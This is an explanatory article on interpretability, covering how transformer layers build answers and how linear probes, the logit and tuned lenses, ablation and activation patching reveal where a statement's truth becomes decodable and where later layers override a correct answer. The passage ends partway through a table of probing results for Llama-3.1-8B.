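# How truth appears and is overridden across the layers of a language model

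## How a language model builds its answer layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next; a program picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Most current models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of similar layers in a fixed order. Researchers can record the network's internal state after any layer, and they increasingly study how much information about truth these records contain.

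A simple classifier given only a language model's internal state after a middle layer can often tell true sentences from false ones, and sometimes the right answer to a question can already be recovered from that state. The model's final output may still be false. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally as well as what they output, have offered several explanations for this, which do not all agree. Understanding them requires some familiarity with how a transformer uses a prompt to predict the next word.

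### From a prompt to a running state

A model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" first cuts it into tokens, the units it reads, which can be whole words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each of the prompt's five words as one token, as well as each of the two answers of interest, Canberra (correct) and Sydney (a common mistake).

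A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Every position in the prompt now has its own running vector, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, argued for calling this vector the *residual stream*. They compared it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information through it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position, and 32 layers add to it in turn.

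Each layer contains two kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. For the position of "is", a head computes a weight for every position up to and including "is", mixes what it reads from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Later positions are off limits, so no word can draw on words that come after it. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. An *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) then takes the stream at a single position, passes it through two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and adds its own result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. For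 any one position, then:

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

The stream at "is" starts as the vector for the word "is". Information about Australia or about capitals has to reach it through attention, which takes several layers. *MicroLens* (2026) traces this build-up in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In 92% of the 25 US prompts that the model answered correctly, one of the paper's two readout methods found the state's name at the last position in an earlier layer than the capital's name. The median layers were 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. Replacing Texas with California in the stream at the word "Dallas" made the model answer Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. For cities elsewhere in the world, the capital appeared no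 later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital.

### The output as a sum

The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, after the last layer. A final normalisation rescales that vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by the *output matrix* (many papers call it the unembedding matrix), which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the row for Canberra by the vector gives one number, the *logit* of Canberra. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token that leads another by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and a lead of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

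The final stream equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers added, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. So, leaving the normalisation aside for a moment, the logit of a token is itself a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each layer. Here are invented numbers for a model with three layers:

| Component | Adds to Canberra | Adds to Sydney | Canberra so far | Sydney so far | Probability of Canberra |
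|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Layer 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Layer 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 38% |

The last column treats the two tokens as if they were the whole vocabulary. Stopping the computation after layer 2 would give the correct answer, but letting it finish gives Sydney. Layer 3 raises Canberra's logit from 3.5 to 4.0 and erases nothing, but Sydney wins because its logit rises more. Real layers may also remove information by writing the negative of something already in the stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The output alone doesn't show whether a layer removed the correct answer or raised a wrong one above it.

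The normalisation complicates the table a little. Once its fixed parts are folded into the output matrix, it multiplies every term within one run by the same factor, which changes the size of the gaps but not the order. But the factor depends on the size of the whole stream, which changes from layer to layer, so a total taken after layer 2 is not quite on the same scale as one taken at the end.

The table describes one run after the fact and doesn't predict what would happen if a layer were removed. Removing layer 2 would not simply subtract 3.0 from Canberra and 0.5 from Sydney, because layer 3 computes its output from a stream that includes layer 2's output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing one term also changes the later terms, in non-linear ways. It concludes that methods for reading intermediate states must be justified by their results, because the additive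 architecture alone doesn't justify them. This caution applies to any method that claims to show what a model "would have answered" at layer 20.

Still, factual recall in real models does look like a sum of partial contributions. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, an openly available research model, completes short factual prompts. Some attention heads read from the subject, such as Germany, and raise the scores of related tokens, such as German, Rhine and BMW, whatever the prompt asks. Other heads read from the relation ("has capital city") and raise the scores of many capitals, such as London, Rome and Canberra, almost regardless of the country. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks further raise the scores of tokens that fit the relation. Berlin gets the highest score because it fits both the subject and the relation.

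If the same account holds for the Australian prompt, heads that read "Australia" raise Sydney's score, and Canberra wins because heads that read "capital" give it an extra boost. Sydney would start out close behind Canberra. One limitation of the study is that Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct whenever the right token was among its top ten, though it was usually first. Their preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division between subject and relation heads may be less clear in those models.

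### Examples in the prompt, and heads that copy from them

A prompt can also contain worked examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the expected answer is Cairo, even though the prompt has no instruction to name capitals (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term *few-shot* for prompts with several examples (typically 10 to 100), *one-shot* for a single example, and *zero-shot* for an instruction alone. The model's weights stay fixed, so any "learning" happens inside the computation for that one prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

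Examples also give the model something to copy, which can lead it to a wrong answer when their labels are wrong. The best-known copying component is the *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat".

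The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the stream at "sat" now carries the information "preceded by cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer looks for positions preceded by "cat", puts most of its attention on "sat", and raises the logit of "sat". Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar circuits also do approximate matching, where the earlier item only has to resemble the current one. Approximate matching matters more for few-shot prompts, because a new question seldom repeats an old one word for word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens, and traced word-level translation to them.

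Researchers disagree about how much of few-shot performance comes from induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) concludes that they play an essential role, based on experiments that removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the best prefix-matching scores. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot performance depended mostly on *function vector heads*, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate (such as "give the capital"). These heads tend to be slightly deeper in the model than induction heads. Part of the disagreement arises because some heads do both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters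 dropped about as little as when they removed heads at random.

That result seems better controlled to me, but it concerns how models get few-shot tasks right. Copying heads could still cause errors when the examples are wrong, as the false induction heads in later work appear to do.

### Two things called truth, and two ways of measuring

Papers about truth inside language models measure two different things, which people often conflate. *Statement truth* is whether a sentence in the input is true. Poulis and colleagues give models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", record the stream at the final full stop, and train a probe, a small classifier, to separate true from false. The model doesn't need to answer anything. *Answer correctness* is whether the model's own reply is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement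 Confounding*, gives the example of a model that answers "What is 14 x 14?" with 197 instead of 196. The state of interest is the one at the last token of the reply.

The Australian example also raises two separate questions. If a user types "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the question is whether the residual stream after "Sydney" carries a signal that the sentence is false. If the user types "The capital of Australia is" and the model is about to output "Sydney", the question is whether an earlier layer favoured "Canberra". Evidence about one does not settle the other, because a model could carry a clear signal that someone else's sentence is false but no comparable signal about its own mistakes, for example if it makes most of those mistakes when it lacks the fact.

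According to Lu, a probe that seems to detect whether a model's answer is correct may instead be detecting whether the model judges its own answer correct, because the two usually agree. In the illustration, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether 197 is correct. Lu collected answers that four models of up to 14 billion parameters had misjudged. On these, the usual correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected.

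Both papers score their probes by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing yields 0.5, and 1 means that every true item scores higher than every false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

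An AUROC near 0 is informative too, because it means the probe sorts the items almost perfectly but backwards. Poulis and colleagues saw this in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they applied a probe trained on plain statements to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still mislabel many statements if the cut-off between "true" and "false" is in the wrong place.

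Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models differ in how many layers they have, and the larger model does not always have more. Among the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers and the one with 410 million has 24, so layer 16 is the last layer of the first model but only two thirds of the way through the second. Researchers therefore often report *relative depth*, a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers. In the Gemma example, the state and its capital became readable at relative depths of about 0.68 and 0.79. Lu averages results over relative depths from 0.40 to 0.80, or layers 13 to 25 in a 32-layer model, which avoids picking a favourable layer for each model separately. Relative depth is only a convention, since nothing in the architecture ensures that two models reach the same stage of a computation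 at the same relative depth.

Two questions remain. At which layer does the truth of a statement, or the correctness of an answer, become readable in the stream? And do later layers preserve it through to the output, or do they, like layer 3 in the table, add enough in the opposite direction to outweigh it?

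## Reading an intermediate layer: probes, lenses and interventions

Both questions require a method for turning a vector of several thousand numbers into a verdict that someone can check. Such a method is called a *readout*. The common readouts are the linear probe, which a researcher trains on labelled examples, and two "lenses" that reuse the model's own output matrix. A readout shows what an outsider can recover from a state. To find out whether the model relies on that information, a researcher has to change the state and observe the output.

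### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For statement truth, with h as the state at one layer and one position:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records h, and searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. The researcher then tests the probe on statements kept out of the training. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

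A simpler version skips the search. The researcher averages the states of the true statements (μ_T) and of the false ones (μ_F), and uses the difference as the weights:

w = μ_T − μ_F and b = −w · (μ_T + μ_F) / 2

The constant b puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and true statements average (2, 1) while false ones average (0, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and b = −2. A new statement with the state (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 − 2 = 1, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true. This *difference-in-means* probe ignores the second number because both groups have the same average there. A logistic probe could still give that number some weight if this improved its fit to the training statements. The added weight makes the probe more accurate on new statements if the pattern is real, but less accurate if the pattern is an accident of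 the sample.

### Why high probe accuracy is a low bar

With 1,000 statements and a state of 4,096 numbers, some choice of w and b will almost always fit all 1,000 labels, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Testing on new statements rules out this kind of overfitting. But a probe can also pass that test by using a feature that only correlates with truth in the dataset, or by computing the answer itself from other information in the state.

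Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag out of 45, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. They call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

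Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Probe accuracy can therefore rise or fall across layers for reasons unrelated to the property the probe is supposed to measure.

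Selectivity has its own weakness because control accuracy depends on the state as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially under all three probing methods tested. Low selectivity may therefore just mean that the state preserves word identity well.

Truth datasets seldom allow this kind of control, because each statement occurs once and no word carries a fixed label. Researchers shuffle the labels instead. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this with probes that predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on multiple-choice questions. The probe trained on random labels stayed at chance, which the paper takes as a sign that its real probes read out information and don't compute the answer themselves. That inference looks too strong, because any probe trained on noise should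 end up at chance on new questions, however much it can compute. Shuffled labels mainly help detect experimental mistakes, such as test items that leaked into the training set.

A more demanding control is a classifier that has no access to the model's internal states. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. The same comparison suits truth probes. If the true statements in a dataset mostly mention famous cities and the false ones mostly mention obscure towns, a classifier that reads only the words will separate them, so only the accuracy a probe adds beyond that classifier's should count in its favor.

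An even simpler baseline for judging whether an answer is correct is to ask the model how confident it is. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, asking each to rate its own answer from 0 to 100, and compared the results with random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) trained on internal states and on features taken from lenses. On TriviaQA, asking Llama-2-13B gave 59.9% accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones, hardly better than the 59.1% from always choosing the more common verdict, while the lens features gave 77.9%. For the newer Llama-3-8B, however, asking was at least as accurate as reading the internals, with 78.9% against 78.2% for the lens features and 75.9% for the best hidden layer.

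If a probe passes all these controls, its success shows only that a weighted sum of the state at this layer and position carries information that correlates with the label, at least for inputs like those in the dataset. It does not show whether the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, cites experiments in which a probe learned to predict a property that the model did not need for its task.

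A probe's failure supports even weaker conclusions than its success. *Excess Separability* notes that a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen place. In *Reasoning Theater*, for example, a linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 25%, while an attention probe, which learns which token positions to read from, reached 87.98%.

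### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 with a simple recipe, which is to treat an intermediate state as if it were the final one:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

W_U is the output matrix, and LayerNorm is the final normalisation, which subtracts the average of the state's numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which the example below leaves out.)

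Take a model whose state has four numbers, and suppose that the state at "is" in "The capital of Australia is" equals (5, 1, 5, 1) after layer 20. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Let the row for Canberra in W_U be (1, 0, 2, 0) and the row for Sydney (0, 1, 2, 0). Multiplying and adding gives:

- Canberra: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3
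- Sydney: 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1

Between these two tokens, the lens gives Canberra a probability of 88%. If the remaining layers add (−2, 6, 2, 2), the final state is (3, 7, 7, 3), which normalises to (−1, 1, 1, −1). The logits are then 1 for Canberra and 3 for Sydney, so the model outputs Sydney. This is an override, meaning that an intermediate readout favours the correct answer but the final output doesn't. The correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token summarises the change, falling here from +2 to −2. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the *truth margin* and tracks it layer by layer, alongside a logistic probe for correctness.

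In the example, the two rows differ only in their first two entries, so the choice between Canberra and Sydney depends only on whether the first number of the state exceeds the second. If the fourth number carried a truth signal, a probe could find it but the lens could not.

### Does a good lens score imply a good probe score?

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, rely on the lens for most of their results because they consider high lens accuracy more meaningful than high probe accuracy. They argue that high probe accuracy shows that the answer is decodable, which is often easy to achieve in high-dimensional states, while high lens accuracy shows that the state encodes the answer along a direction the model later decodes from. They add that high lens accuracy implies high probe accuracy, but the reverse need not hold.

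The implication follows almost directly from the formulas, at least for a fixed pair of labels. Choosing between Canberra and Sydney with the lens amounts to using a linear probe whose weights are the difference between their two rows, here (1, −1, 0, 0), so the best possible linear probe on the same state must do at least as well. (The match isn't perfect, because the learned shift in LayerNorm can move the cut-off slightly from one input to the next.) But the probe researchers train may be worse than the best possible one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-13B, classifiers trained on lens features beat classifiers trained on raw hidden states by ten points. The comparison is uneven, because the lens features came from all layers at once, but it does show that a trained classifier can miss information that a lens reveals.

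Linear probes can recover a count that the logit lens usually misses. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave Qwen3-8B passages with questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?". At the best layer, linear probes on intermediate states accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the true counts (R² = 0.997). The logit lens on the same states picked the right number at most 23.4% of the time. The directions that encoded the count were almost at right angles to the output matrix's rows for the digits, with a cosine of 0.032 or less.

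Part of this gap may arise because Garcia averaged the states over the positions of the counted items, and the model never applies its output matrix to such an average. The probe already reached an R² of 0.977 at the first layer measured, before the model could have done much counting, so some of the signal may come from the averaging. At the last token, where the model does apply the output matrix, the lens did better but still peaked at 41.6%.

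Garcia's repair experiment is more convincing. Retraining only the nine rows of the output matrix that stand for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits. This amounts to fitting a linear probe to the final state, so the state held much more information about the count than the original output matrix extracted. The repair did not fix ordinary text generation, where the model with the new rows scored 0%. The paper is a single-author preprint on one kind of task, but it supports the claim by Halawi and colleagues that decodable information can lie outside the directions the output uses.

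Probes and lenses can also find the same answer at different layers. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B typically found the answer to analogy questions at earlier layers than the lens did. Any claim that an answer "appears at layer 20" should therefore name the readout used.

The lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn the task itself, which is why *Reason to Rote* (2025) used it alongside probes to study memorised answers. When the lens finds the correct answer, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the hidden state contains it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the lens alone found the correct answer in 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5%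 at the final layer. Patchscopes alone found it in 24.4% of steps. The paper concludes that the lens is conservative, but Patchscopes runs further layers on the copied state, so the model may have worked out some of those extra answers after the copy.

### Where the logit lens breaks down

The lens assumes that an intermediate layer encodes things in the same way as the final one, which is often untrue, especially in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The paper also found that the lens is biased, favouring some tokens whatever the text. Averaged over many passages, its probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most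 layers, where 0 means identical distributions. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared were only 0.0068 bits apart, though the largest is 75 times the size of the smallest.

Early layers are also hard to read with the lens in recent models. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three chat models whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. Lens accuracy stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32. Guessing between A and B would score about 50%, so the near-zero score means that the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B. The curve can look completely different depending on whether a study scores the lens over the whole vocabulary or only over the possible answers.

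### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues address the mismatch by inserting a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. The matrix can move information from where layer ℓ stores it to where the output matrix reads it. In the four-number example, if layer 20 stored the evidence for Canberra in the fourth number and later layers routinely moved it to the first, training could set A₂₀ to make the same move. The vector stands in for whatever the skipped layers add on average.

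For each token in a body of text, the optimiser adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output distribution. Where possible, the text came from held-out slices of each model's own training data; otherwise it came mostly from the Pile, a public collection. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. It leaves the model itself unchanged and uses no labels for truth or correctness.

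This choice of target guards against the problem with ordinary probes, because training does not reward the lens for learning truths that the model's output lacks. A tuned-lens reading at layer 10 is the best prediction of the model's final output that a matrix and a vector can produce from that layer's state. It should therefore lean towards the final answer, so if the tuned lens favours Canberra and the output is Sydney, the disagreement is harder to dismiss than it would be with an ordinary probe. However, the lens is trained on ordinary documents, few of which resemble a prompt full of wrong examples.

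The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth the team compared. The team also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions in the state that most affected the lens's output, then erased each one from the model's own state. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none mattered to the lens alone. In another test, on Pythia-160M, erasures changed the outputs of the lens and the model more similarly at later layers than at earlier ones.

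Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to record the top token at each layer of four models, given Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English text, such as "the", compared with about a third at the output. Roughly 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers promote common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

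The researchers recognized that the tuned lens itself might be putting frequent tokens on top in early layers, since the logit lens shows almost the opposite, with rare tokens on top. In one test, they compared the average probability that each lens gives to each token with the model's final average. The tuned lens matched it closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. But the tuned lens is trained to do something close to this. A lens that could get no information from a layer would learn the overall token frequencies, and so would also put "the" on top. In a more direct test, they retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. It remains unclear whether the early layers "guess" or hold too little information for any lens to read.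 Either way, an early reading of "the" is no evidence about what the model would answer.

The layer at which a token first ranks top also depends on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, words like "the" and "of" ranked first from around layer 5 on average, and single-token answers to factual questions from around layer 15. For answers of several tokens, the first token ranked first from around layer 25. The averages for factual questions include only answers the model got right, so they leave out cases where a correct answer appeared in a middle layer but was lost by the output.

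Neither lens removes *label bias*, a tendency to favour one label regardless of the input. On a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative", Gupta and colleagues found that, on average, Pythia-6.9B leaned towards "positive" until the last layer. Suppose that the lens ranks "positive" above "negative" at layer 20 for all 100 reviews in a dataset, half of which are positive. It scores 50%, but every positive review that the model finally gets wrong will look like a correct answer lost in the later layers, even though the intermediate state contained no judgement of the review. Studies can guard against this by randomising which label goes with which answer, as Singh and colleagues did. They can also use calibrated accuracy, as Halawi and colleagues did, which compares each label's probability with its own typical value across the dataset.

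### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component, such as an attention head or a whole layer, and comparing the model's output before and after. The result depends on what replaces the component. Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of heads to zero, but note that if a head's output is far from zero on average, zeroing it gives the rest of the model inputs that never occur in normal use, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input, which keeps the model's internal state closer to normal.

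Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a late head adds 2.5 to Sydney's logit on the Australian prompt and 2.0 on an average prompt. Ignoring effects on later layers, zeroing the head lowers Sydney's logit by 2.5, while mean ablation lowers it by 0.5, the part of the head's contribution that is specific to this prompt.

The logit lens is a severe form of ablation, because reading layer 20 with it is equivalent to zeroing the output of every later layer. The tuned lens replaces those zeros with a learned constant, b_ℓ.

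If ablating a component changes the answer, the model needed that component in that run. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the component plays no role, since another component may do the same job.

### Activation patching and the recovery ratio

Activation patching replaces a state with one from a different run of the same model. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the method in three runs, using the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first run processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its states. The second processes the Colosseum prompt as usual and produces Rome. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but swaps in a stored state from the first run at one layer and position. If the output becomes Paris, that state was enough to change the answer. In their demonstration, copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" had this effect, even though the logit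 lens ranked France first at that point and Paris only third.

For questions about truth, the *clean* run usually gives the correct answer and the *corrupted* run contains something misleading. Researchers often summarise the effect of a patch with a recovery ratio:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measure taken in a different run, for example Canberra's logit minus Sydney's. Suppose the plain prompt gives a gap of +3, and adding "I think it is Sydney" changes it to −1. Copying the clean run's state at the last position after layer 18 into the run with the misleading prompt gives +2. The recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, or 0.75. If a patch at layer 5 gives −0.8, its recovery is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the measure, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The value is negative if the patch moves the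 measure further from the clean result, and above 1 if it overshoots that result.

The ratio calls for some care:

- It depends on the measure. Converting the same gaps into probabilities gives Canberra 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted one and 88% in the patched one, and the recovery becomes about 0.9.
- It isn't a share. Patches at two different layers can each recover 0.75, because the same information passes through both.
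- At the last position, patching after the final layer always gives exactly 1, because the output depends on nothing else. The informative part is the depth at which recovery starts to rise.
- If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable.

Patching can also test a lens. Gupta and colleagues took states from prompts that asked whether a text was positive or negative and copied them into exam prompts with options A to D. After early-layer patches, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter. After later ones, it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top of the ranking. The same agreement held for GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B but failed for Llama-3-8B, where invalid options such as "neutral" ranked among the top choices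 and delayed the lens's estimate. A single such token can upset this criterion.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the state separates true from false, or right from wrong, on data like the training set | That the model uses this information; that the probe tracks truth and not something that accompanies it |
| Logit lens | The state already favours an answer along the directions that the output matrix reads | That information is absent when the lens misses it; anything reliable about early layers |
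| Tuned lens | Which final output the state at this layer best predicts | Truths that never reach the output; reliable readings on prompts very unlike its training text |
| Ablation | The output changes without this component | What the component encodes; that a component with no effect is unused |
| Activation patching | This state is enough to move the output towards the other run's answer | Which part of the state did it; what share of the behaviour it explains |

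## Where truth first becomes decodable

The earliest layer at which a probe can tell whether a statement is true depends on the range of statements it must handle. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe can classify new sentences like those in its training set from about layer 4 of 32, but it needs the middle layers to also handle sentences containing "not". Researchers worked this out between 2023 and 2026, first asking which word's hidden state to probe.

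### Why the full stop matters

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 models keep information about a statement's truth. Their prompt gave two statements labeled TRUE and FALSE, then a third without a label: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the last statement true. They copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the output from FALSE towards TRUE.

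In LLaMA-2-13B, the informative effect came from copying states at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. This effect was strong up to layer 15 of 40, which suggests that information about whether the statement is true passes through these positions before the model prepares its reply. The strong effects at the city's name and the closing colon are unsurprising. Copying the state at the city's name before the first layer is the same as typing Toronto in the prompt. At the colon, states in late layers already encode the reply, and the logit lens ranks words such as "true" highest.

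No word before "Canada" could hold that verdict, because the sentence could still turn out true or false and attention only reaches earlier tokens. The last word could hold it, but its state also carries a lot of information about the word itself. When Marks and Tegmark plotted states from the last word instead of the full stop, the main pattern was sometimes that statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false. The full stop has little meaning of its own to obscure the verdict. Swapping experiments in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) suggest that information moves to the full stop in early layers. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the words of the first sentence lost their influence at about the layer where its full stop gained it, within the first four layers.

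The full stop is not always the right place to probe. LLaMA-2-70B showed the effect there for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against fixing the position in advance. In its case study, probes trained on last tokens gave confident verdicts on words such as "the" and "of", before the sentence had claimed anything. The position also affects the layer at which truth first appears decodable. Attention in each layer reads the residual stream from the previous layer, so if a model works out the verdict at "Canada", the full stop receives it at least one layer later.

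According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the last token of an answer the model generates often reflects repetition or drift, so the paper's method reads the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead.

### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

Marks and Tegmark did most of their work at one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer, on nine tasks that take progressively more work to check. They used two Llama models with 28 and 32 layers and two Gemma models with 26 and 42 layers. The largest of the four has about 9 billion parameters. Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true, and the probes were trained on 70% of the statements. The false arithmetic answers differ from the right ones by at most 10, so they don't stand out by size. The main experiment presents the statements with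 no question attached.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Task | What the statement requires | Example | Where a probe trained on the task works |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| F1 | One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
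| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late |
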